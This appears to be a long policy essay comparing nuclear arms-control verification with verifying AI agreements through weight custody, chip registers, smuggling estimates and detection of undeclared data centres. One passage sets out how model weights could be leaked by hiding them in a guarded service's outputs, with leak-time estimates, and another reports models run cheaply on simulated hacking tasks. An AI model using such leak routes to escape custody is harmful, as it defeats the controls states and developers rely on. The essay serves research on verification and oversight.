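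The inspectors also had to confirm that a container held what the hosts had declared, without learning anything about the bomb's design. The two countries had built an "information barrier" for this purpose. A germanium detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming through the container wall, and a small computer compared them with those of the declared material, lit a green or red lamp, and erased the measurements. Both sides had to trust the device because they could see only the lamp, so they had designed it together from ordinary parts that each could remove and examine.

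The exercise had some large gaps. The hosts supplied all the equipment used inside the facility, and nobody checked during the visit that it was genuine. The green lamp showed that the right kind of material was present, but not that it came from a real weapon. The sweeps were also very slow.

Later exercises used better tools. In April 2022, France and Germany ran the five-day Nuclear Disarmament Verification (NuDiVe) exercise at a German research centre, with experts from 11 countries. According to the *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, unless plutonium was heavily shielded, detectors at the door could pick up 50 grams of it, less than one per cent of the IAEA's significant quantity. An American device recorded a radiation "template" of the warhead so that inspectors could later confirm they were looking at the same object.

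The NuDiVe teams similarly protected their own files by running each batch of photographs and camera footage through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters that changes if the file does. Inspectors could do the same with an AI model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes secure hardware that would confirm that the weights an inspector tests are the ones the developer trained or deployed.

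A matching hash proves only that two files are identical, not that no other copies exist. A matching radiation template is stronger evidence because a warhead in one container cannot also be in another building. Inspectors also have no equivalent of scanning for warheads at a facility's exit, because encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data, which data centres legitimately send out in large volumes.

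South Africa had no warheads for inspectors to track, because the government had dismantled its six bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It revealed the programme only in 1993. The IAEA's inspectors checked how much highly enriched uranium remained, used years of operating records to estimate how much the enrichment plant could have produced, and concluded that the two amounts were consistent.

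This worked because any uranium the plant had made still had to exist somewhere. An AI inspector could similarly try to use a data centre's records to estimate how much training its chips could have done. That would give an upper limit on how many large models a country had trained, but not on how many copies it had made of them.

### Bomb designs could be copied too

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can partly answer this by pointing out that bomb designs are also information, and that governments never managed to keep them secret. Soviet spies obtained American designs in the 1940s. Libya bought drawings from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and handed them over in early 2004 without having built a weapon. Governments could still control nuclear weapons after these leaks because a drawing is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and, as *AI and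 the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes, reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed.

On this view, weights are like a warhead's drawings and chips are like its uranium. I think this is only partly right, because chips still matter after the weights have been copied, but much less than before.

The hardest part of building a bomb comes after the design, so someone who copies a design still has to do it. Training a model takes tens of thousands of chips, but that work is finished before there is a trained model to copy, so someone who copies the model only has to run it.

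### What it takes to run a copy

Kimi K3, one of the largest models that anyone can download, gives an idea of the hardware involved. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in 4 bits, which comes to at least 1.4 terabytes. Recent data-centre chips each have between about 80 and 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding the model in memory takes at least 5 of the largest or 18 of the smallest. Moonshot recommends 64 or more closely linked chips, and 64 is roughly one eight-hundredth of the 50,000 in the training example.

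A rough calculation shows what 64 chips can do. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, and running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight in use. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the training example:

64 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 120,000 tokens a second

Real systems are much slower than this, partly because chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At a tenth of that speed, the cluster would produce 12,000 tokens a second, enough for 240 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Serving 100 million people who each used 10,000 tokens a day would require about 60,000 such chips.

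Running a model takes many chips for some uses but not for others. A country that wanted to use a stolen model across its economy would need equipment on the scale of a training cluster, which inspectors might see. A small team of hackers would need much less. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model finished the attack, and the network had no active defenders, so the test shows that an attempt is cheap but gives little evidence about whether it would succeed.

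In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, that GLM-5.3, a later version, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. An entry from August 2025 found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. An inspector searching for copies of models that small would have no data centre to look for.

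### How fast a copied model ages

A 1950s warhead can still destroy a city, but a two-year-old model is a poor substitute for a new one. Copies that inspectors cannot find may not matter much if they lose their value quickly. The lag between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the best closed models is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI, AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have all estimated this lag.

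| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag behind the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking skills of two open models | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

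The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on the long simulated attack, though it had fewer long tests and trusts that comparison less. All of the figures are under a year, and they reflect separate training rather than copying, since the companies behind open models train their own on their own chips. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects its abilities for some months, after which a similar model is likely to be free to download.

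Closed models are improving fast enough for a stolen copy to fall behind. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a copy of a frontier model would be 14 points behind a year after it was stolen. That is almost twice the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026, which was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

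The fact that copies fall behind newer models matters most in a contest between states, where each side compares its best model with the other's. It is less reassuring when the danger is a particular task, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model appears, unless defenders have used the time to prepare. An agreement might also weaken the effect, since stricter limits on development would make a hidden copy more valuable. Daley's version would let both countries keep building stronger models, so old copies would keep losing ground. But a treaty that halved the pace of progress would also halve the rate at which a stolen model fell behind, and under a complete halt the stolen model would stay at the frontier.

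### Copying through the front door

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Fox News reported. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models since 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reported.

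This should worry an inspector because it takes so little computing. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. Training a one-trillion-weight model on them would take about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, around one six-hundredth of the earlier training run, and could fall far below any compute threshold. The developer would need a capable model to start from, but could download one.

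It is less clear how much distillation achieves. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that it could yield products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported. Copies that fit this description could still be worse at everything else. The open models' longer lag on AISI's extended attack is consistent with that, but it could also have other causes, such as weaker training for long tasks.

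### Keeping the weights in one place

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft.

Monitoring how people use a model means monitoring every copy of it, so Scher and Thiergart think a promising approach is to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and to watch that data centre closely. This would be a form of chain of custody. Inspectors can begin to follow a warhead decades after its manufacture, but they would have to begin following a model before anyone could copy it, so the approach can't cover any model that exists today.

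The large size of the weights file makes it slower to steal. Suppose a guarded data centre can send out only the model's answers, and a thief inside hides the weights in them. Each token can carry about 2 bytes. At 12,000 tokens a second, the 64-chip cluster would need about 16 months to leak one terabyte, even if every token were stolen data. The 60,000-chip service could do it in about 12 hours. Hiding the data in plausible answers would slow both down considerably, but a popular commercial model is still much harder to contain than one with a few hundred users.

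*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check on this route. A separate server tests a random sample of the answers to see whether the model would have produced them. The paper states that this method cannot protect weights by itself. For example, an insider could carry the weights out on a drive without sending any answers.

### What would settle the matter

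The most useful evidence on whether trained models can be protected from copying would come from test attacks on a guarded data centre by teams with the skills and budget of a major intelligence service. If the teams repeatedly failed to get a terabyte of model weights out, governments could reasonably assume that a new model was still in the data centre where it was trained. If they succeeded, an agreement would have to rely on stopping forbidden training runs before they finished.

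Researchers could also measure the smallest cluster on which a new model can carry out a specific dangerous task from start to finish against active defenders. If the task required thousands of chips, inspectors would still have a large cluster to look for. The cheap attempts in AISI's tests suggest that hacking requires far fewer, though the number may differ for other dangers.

The effect of distillation should become easier to judge if American companies shut out the accounts they accuse of it. If open models then fall further behind, much of their progress came from copying answers, and restricting access would slow them down. If the lag stays at four to eight months, their developers can match recent frontier models with their own chips and methods, and guarding one company's weights will delay the spread of those models' abilities by less than a year.

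## Counting chips as inspectors count fissile material

Inspectors can't count the copies of a trained model, so a limit on training has to rest on something they can count earlier, and advanced chips are the only serious candidate. Chips have more in common with the machines that enrich uranium than with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which supporters of chip control usually compare them to. This difference affects how much inspectors can learn from counting chips.

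### Chips resemble centrifuges more than plutonium

Fissile material ends up inside the weapon, but the chips used to train a model stay in the data centre and can be used to train another the next day. Gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238, are reusable in the same way.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which reflect both how much uranium a plant processes and how far it raises the concentration of uranium-235. The units are roughly comparable to FLOP for training. Making one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, about 28 kg at 90 per cent enrichment, takes around 5,400 units if the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235. A simple centrifuge of the type Iran first installed produces about one unit a year, so 5,400 of them could make that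 quantity in a year and 22,000 could make it in 90 days. Similarly, a developer can finish a training run quickly with many chips or slowly with fewer.

The comparison also holds for partly finished products. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which some research reactors use as fuel, has already undergone about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade. Similarly, a developer who starts from an existing model skips most of the computing, so a threshold that applied only to models trained from scratch would leave a large gap.

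The analogy with fissile material fails at the product. Enriched uranium stays behind for inspectors to weigh and sample, and enrichment plants scatter particles that can be detected some distance away. Baker sees no obvious counterpart to those particles in AI. In South Africa, the IAEA compared an enrichment plant's possible output with the uranium that remained. Inspectors of AI cannot repeat that check because a trained model leaves no physical trace, so they have to rely on the machines alone.

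The IAEA's ordinary safeguards count uranium but not centrifuges. The main exception was the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. According to Baker, the agency continuously monitored the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored spare ones, using methods such as counting and numbering items, and Iran had to seek approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. This is probably the closest precedent for a register of chips. Iran stopped applying these measures in February 2021, and the IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors the country had made. A register of AI chips would have a similar gap, covering every chip sold before the agreement began.

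### How many chips would matter

To set a significant quantity for chips, someone has to choose a training run and work backwards. Take 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than the one-trillion-weight example earlier. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds:

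10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

At 2025 prices they would have cost about $1 billion.

The figure of 32,000 chips depends more on assumptions than the IAEA's 8 kg does. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000. The calculation also assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would halve the number of chips again. Still, 32,000 is good enough to show how accurate a count would have to be.

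Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, which count a faster chip as several H100s. Its May 2026 essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a total of around 20 million. The table compares that with the world's roughly 550 tonnes of separated plutonium.

| What an inspector must not miss | Amount | Share of the world's stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips for 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days | 320,000 | 1 in 62 |
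| Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 1 in 620 |
| Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | 1 in 6,200 |
| Chips for 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | 320 | 1 in 62,000 |
| Plutonium for one bomb | 8 kg | 1 in 69,000 |

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheat would have to hide about a hundred times as large a share of the stock as with plutonium. At 10²⁴ that advantage has almost gone. (Much of the plutonium belongs to weapon states and has never been under IAEA safeguards, so the comparison is one of scale only.)

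The stock is also growing fast. Epoch estimates that it tripled in 2025, which implies about 13 million H100-equivalents of new chips that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the recent trend in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, they will add about 33 million more and bring the total above 50 million. Then 32,000 chips would be about one in 1,600 of the total.

### Counting items and weighing material

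One clear advantage of chips over plutonium is that they can be counted individually. Inside a reprocessing plant, plutonium is dissolved in acid and runs through tanks and pipes, so inspectors have to estimate the amount from volumes and samples.

Engineers designed Japan's Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 per cent, the IAEA's planning figure for such plants, comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The amount that could disappear unnoticed is larger than this. If 80 kg is one standard deviation, inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm can only be confident of noticing a loss of about 2.9 times as much:

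2.9 × 80 kg ≈ 230 kg, or 29 significant quantities

Accounting for the material every month reduces the amount handled per period to about 670 kg and the smallest detectable loss to about 20 kg. A thief could still avoid detection by taking a little each month, so the IAEA also relies on cameras, seals and sensors in the pipes.

A chip can carry a serial number, and two honest people counting the same rack should get the same answer. Numbering also makes random checks very efficient. Suppose the world had a complete register of 20 million H100s and someone had removed 32,000 of them, or 0.16 per cent, without changing the entries. Inspectors could name serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. After 1,440 requests their chance of hitting at least one missing chip would be:

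1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

A few inspection teams could do that in weeks. It would be harder to know what a missing chip meant, because chips fail, technicians swap them and clerks mistype numbers. If one entry in a thousand were wrong for innocent reasons, the same 1,440 requests would turn up one or two false alarms, about as many as the real diversion would produce. A chip register would therefore have to be much more accurate than an ordinary company's equipment list.

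The number also has to be hard to transfer from one chip to another. American prosecutors have described relabelled goods in cases of alleged chip smuggling, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A sticker on a server is weak evidence about the chips inside it, and an identifier built into each chip would be much better.

Sampling also has a more basic limit. It can show that a registered chip is missing, but it can't detect a chip that was never registered, because inspectors draw the sample from the register.

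### Who makes the chips and who owns them

A register of new chips would start from a small number of factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how concentrated chip production is. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which argues that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC's production processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

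Design is less concentrated, and Nvidia's share is smaller than people often assume. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip shipments, gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025. The last column shows them divided by 32,000.

| Designer | Shipments in H100-equivalents | Share | Training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP they could support every 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% | 92 |
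| Google | 976,000 | 22% | 30 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | 7 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | 7 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | 4 |

Google has grown since then. Epoch estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. This growth matters to an inspector because Nvidia sells to thousands of customers through server companies and resellers, while Google has kept most of its chips in its own data centres and has only recently begun to sell them.

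Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the records of these five American companies would cover most of an inventory. The main difficulty is the remaining 29 per cent, which is spread among all other owners. It amounts to 5.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, about 180 times the significant quantity.

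### Chips that have already gone missing

No international register lists the chips sold so far. The estimates above are reconstructions from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories, because the makers do not consistently disclose exact sales. In most of Epoch's ranges for particular chips, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. Huawei is the only Chinese designer it includes.

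Smuggling cases give some idea of how many chips can go untracked. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and people have repeatedly evaded the rules. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, over 130 of the company's flagship B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that US federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to China through a front company.

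Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The allegations made public by the end of 2025 add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but plenty of other smuggling must go unnoticed. One estimate scales up the known diversions to account for undetected cases and gives about 530,000. Another multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each might sell and gives about 700,000. Combined, they give a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and perhaps a third of China's.

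The two methods agree fairly well, but each depends on a guess. For the diversion estimate, Epoch assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling, with a middle value of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch borrowed part of its resale method from that work, so the two organisations' estimates are not independent.

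If 32,000 chips count as one significant quantity, the central estimate is about 20 significant quantities, with a range of 9 to 50. No safeguarded nuclear plant is known to have lost as much as one significant quantity of nuclear material.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, looks most like nuclear accountancy. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own catalogue of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 chips is in effect material unaccounted for. There could be an innocent explanation, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, found that the company has a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4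 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, and at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in the six months to January 2026. These numbers are far smaller than Epoch's, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

All this is evidence against relying on sellers and customs officers to keep track of chips, but it is weaker evidence against a register that China had agreed to. Reselling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so nobody there currently has to report them. Under an agreement like Daley's, Chinese law would require their owners to report them. China would then have to give the United States a list of smuggled chips, and the deal would probably have to include an amnesty, because the owners would want a promise that no one would prosecute them or take the chips away.

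### Chinese chips, gaming cards and rented computing

China also makes its own chips, and sellers in the United States or Taiwan have no records of those. Huawei's output is small beside Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But an inspector cares about absolute numbers, and in late 2025 Huawei was shipping enough chips every quarter for four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. American inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories, or at least to their gates.

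Consumer chips are a smaller problem for now. A top gaming card does very roughly a fifth as much AI arithmetic as an H100, so replacing 32,000 H100s would take about 160,000 cards. Gaming cards also have less memory and lack the fast links that large training runs need. But nobody could register every gaming card, and the problem would grow if the threshold fell.

Remote rental is harder to deal with because it separates the person who holds a chip from the person who uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies most likely to train a model above the threshold, mostly rent their computing from firms such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Google also rents out much of its computing, which its own AI laboratory then cannot use. An inspector could find every chip at an Oracle site in its declared place and still not know who had trained what on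 them.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which is generally legal under American rules, subject to restrictions on certain users and purposes. Epoch leaves this out of its smuggling estimate. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation in November 2026 found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

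Some customers in the nuclear industry also pay a foreign plant to enrich their uranium, but the enriched uranium has to come back in a container that officials can stop and weigh. A model trained abroad comes back over the internet, so a register of chips would need a matching record of customers and, ideally, a log made by the chips themselves of what they had run.

### How a chip register might work

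Baker has sketched how inspectors could account for chips, mostly using methods that have a nuclear counterpart. He offers the sketch as proof that such a system could be built, not as a recommendation. Each state would report the locations, specifications and unique identifiers of its cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, warehouses and scrapping plants, or in transit between them for a limited time.

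He then goes through the ways a state might cheat and suggests several checks for each:

- A factory might make more chips than it admits. Instruments on the production machines could record output, while monitors watched what the factory bought and what left through its gates, much as American inspectors once watched a Soviet missile plant.
- A data centre might quietly send chips elsewhere. Inspectors could pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips.
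- The operator might reply that the chips in question had just been shipped out. To prevent this, each site could have to keep every chip for a minimum period after it arrived.
- Extra chips might sit in plain sight among the declared ones, or in a hidden room. Inspectors could look up chips they found in the racks, compare the building with its floor plans, and watch the exits during a visit so that nobody could move hardware ahead of them.
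- Staff might claim to have destroyed chips that they had really kept. Inspectors could watch the destruction, or the rules could require old chips to stay in storage until they were obsolete.

The checks overlap, so a state that wanted to use chips in secret would have to defeat several of them. It would have to get the chips out of a monitored factory or data centre, keep them out of the inspectors' sample, and then house and power them somewhere without attracting attention.

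Baker's scheme works best for chips made after it begins. It relies heavily on the argument that no large batch could have left the monitored system without somebody noticing, which doesn't apply to chips that were never in the system. He doesn't explain in any detail how inspectors would establish how many chips already existed when the scheme began.

### Moving the chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty addresses the existing stock directly and is much stricter than Daley's. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

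Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they were, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Each country would have 120 days to find its chips, bring them into monitored sites and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would remove one common source of innocent discrepancies.

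The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards, including the memory and the final assembly, and would stop production at any plant it couldn't monitor. Taiwan makes most of the chips but couldn't easily join such a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which take place under a three-way arrangement with the United States even though Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

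The draft sets the limit at 16 chips partly because of what somebody could do with fewer. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴. Few private individuals own that many, since the set cost around $500,000 in 2025. But eight such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ in about three months, if their owners found a way to train over slow connections. The draft forbids linking clusters in this way, but enforcing the ban would depend on detecting the links.

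Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth tracking down even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The 32,000-chip figure supports this. If the stock is now 50 million, a register that was 99.9 per cent complete would still miss 50,000 chips, enough for one large run. The missing chips would matter less as they aged and wore out, but that takes years. Relying on owners to volunteer their chips would not help much either, because each government would assume that the other was holding some back.

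Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their own limit is 16 chips, well within that difficult range, and they admit it would be challenging to enforce. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would make the search much easier, because a cheat would need 32,000 chips, though not necessarily all in one building. Scher and colleagues also consider having governments declare their sites in stages, the largest within ten days and the next tier within another thirty, but they note that this would give governments more time to hide the smaller ones.

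### Testing whether an initial inventory is possible

The more chips a country has, the more accurate its first inventory has to be. Epoch estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If the total stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States has 14.4 million and China has 2 million. American inspectors would overlook 32,000 if they missed about 1.6 per cent of China's stock, while Chinese inspectors would overlook as many if they missed only 0.2 per cent of the American stock. On these numbers China would have the harder job of checking, although discussions of chip control mostly focus on what China might hide. An agreement between the two governments would not cover the remaining 18 per cent, some 3.6 million H100-equivalents, which is in other countries.

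A trial in one country would test how well inspectors can count chips. Nvidia, AMD and the server companies would list the serial numbers of everything they had shipped there, and data centre owners would separately list everything they held. Inspectors would match the two lists, investigate the differences for 120 days, and count the chips they still couldn't account for. Malaysia or Singapore would be a tougher and more informative test than a country where a few American companies own nearly everything. The organisers could also hide a few thousand chips beforehand to see whether the inspectors noticed.

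If a country with a million chips ended the trial with a few hundred unexplained, an inventory accurate enough to verify a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would look achievable, although a threshold of 10²⁴ would still be too low to verify. If it ended with tens of thousands unexplained, as in the Megaspeed case, the two governments would have to set a higher threshold or accept that for several years neither could rule out a hidden cluster.

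China's declarations would still be the hardest to test. No seller's list would cover the chips that smugglers brought in or that Huawei made, so inspectors would have only the owners' declarations and whatever production records the factories were willing to show. Outside estimates are too imprecise to check the declarations. If Beijing declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents when the true number was a million, its figure would fall well within Epoch's range, and the 600,000 undeclared H100-equivalents would be enough for 18 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

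## Finding undeclared computing

Even a perfect register of declared chips would not show whether a country had others. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq, and much of what they now do about undeclared sites dates from their failure there. AI inspectors would have no equivalent of one of the best tools that came out of that failure, the collection of microscopic traces of uranium. But the computing they were looking for would use over a thousand times as much electricity as a small enrichment plant.

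### Iraq's second programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings at the same complex and at sites the inspectors did not know about. A plant at Tarmiya separated uranium isotopes using calutrons, machines with large magnets. The programme came to light in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, when a defector described the calutrons and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers to search.

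Western intelligence had missed the calutrons too. Calutrons use far more electricity than centrifuges, but the United States had abandoned the method after the Second World War and its analysts weren't looking for it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) name undeclared sites and foreign procurement among the loopholes that Iraq exposed. The main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states that adopt it to declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors already working at a site can ask to enter another building there at two hours' notice.

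The IAEA must identify a suspect site before it can investigate. According to Baker, it does this using voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and its own, more limited information. Such investigations are much more frequent under the Additional Protocol because starting one is politically easier.

### Traces that outlast the work

Environmental sampling lets inspectors check a suspect site even if the owner has removed the equipment. Centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride, a uranium gas. When a little leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle on walls and floors and travel on people's clothes. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a particle with 60 per cent must have come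 from an enrichment plant somewhere.

In 2003 Iran delayed inspectors' access to Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated it before they took samples. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted it had tested centrifuges there. Samples can also show when work took place. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, but the agency's analysis indicated that it had done so several times over about three years.

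Nuclear inspectors who arrive years late may still find evidence on a facility's walls, but computing has no counterpart to this. A training run gives off heat, noise and network traffic only while the chips are running, and the heat from a forbidden run is the same as the heat from a permitted one. An ordinary chip carries no physical record of its past work, and its owner can wipe or replace the disks. AI inspectors would therefore have to find the site while it was running, or at least while the chips were still in it.

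### Kilowatts and megawatts

The electricity supply is where AI is easier to detect. Modern centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours for each of the 5,400 separative work units behind one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium:

5,400 × 50 = 270,000 kWh

270,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 31 kW

That is about what 25 American homes use. Older centrifuges are less efficient, but even if the plant used three times as much power, it would need less than 100 kW.

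For a cluster of 32,000 H100s, the number that could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a suitable formula. It multiplies the power rating of each chip by the number of chips, by 1.82 for the rest of the servers, and by a factor for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 is rated at 0.7 kW, and 1.1 is a reasonable factor for an efficient building:

32,000 × 0.7 × 1.82 × 1.1 ≈ 45,000 kW, or 45 MW

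Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. At that rate, a cluster of 32,000 draws about 42 MW, roughly 1,450 times as much as the centrifuges.

Part of this gap comes from comparing a 90-day job with a year-long one. A country that wanted its uranium in 90 days would need four times as many centrifuges, drawing about 125 kW. The ratio would then fall to 360, which is still very large. An enrichment plant can share a power line with a few shops, while a 45 MW load normally needs its own substation.

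But Iraq's calutrons show the risk of relying too heavily on power demand to find undeclared sites. High demand helps searchers only if they are looking for it and can distinguish it from the demand of other large users.

### What outsiders can see of real data centres

Private researchers already locate large AI sites from public evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. For example, after a news report mentioned new Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

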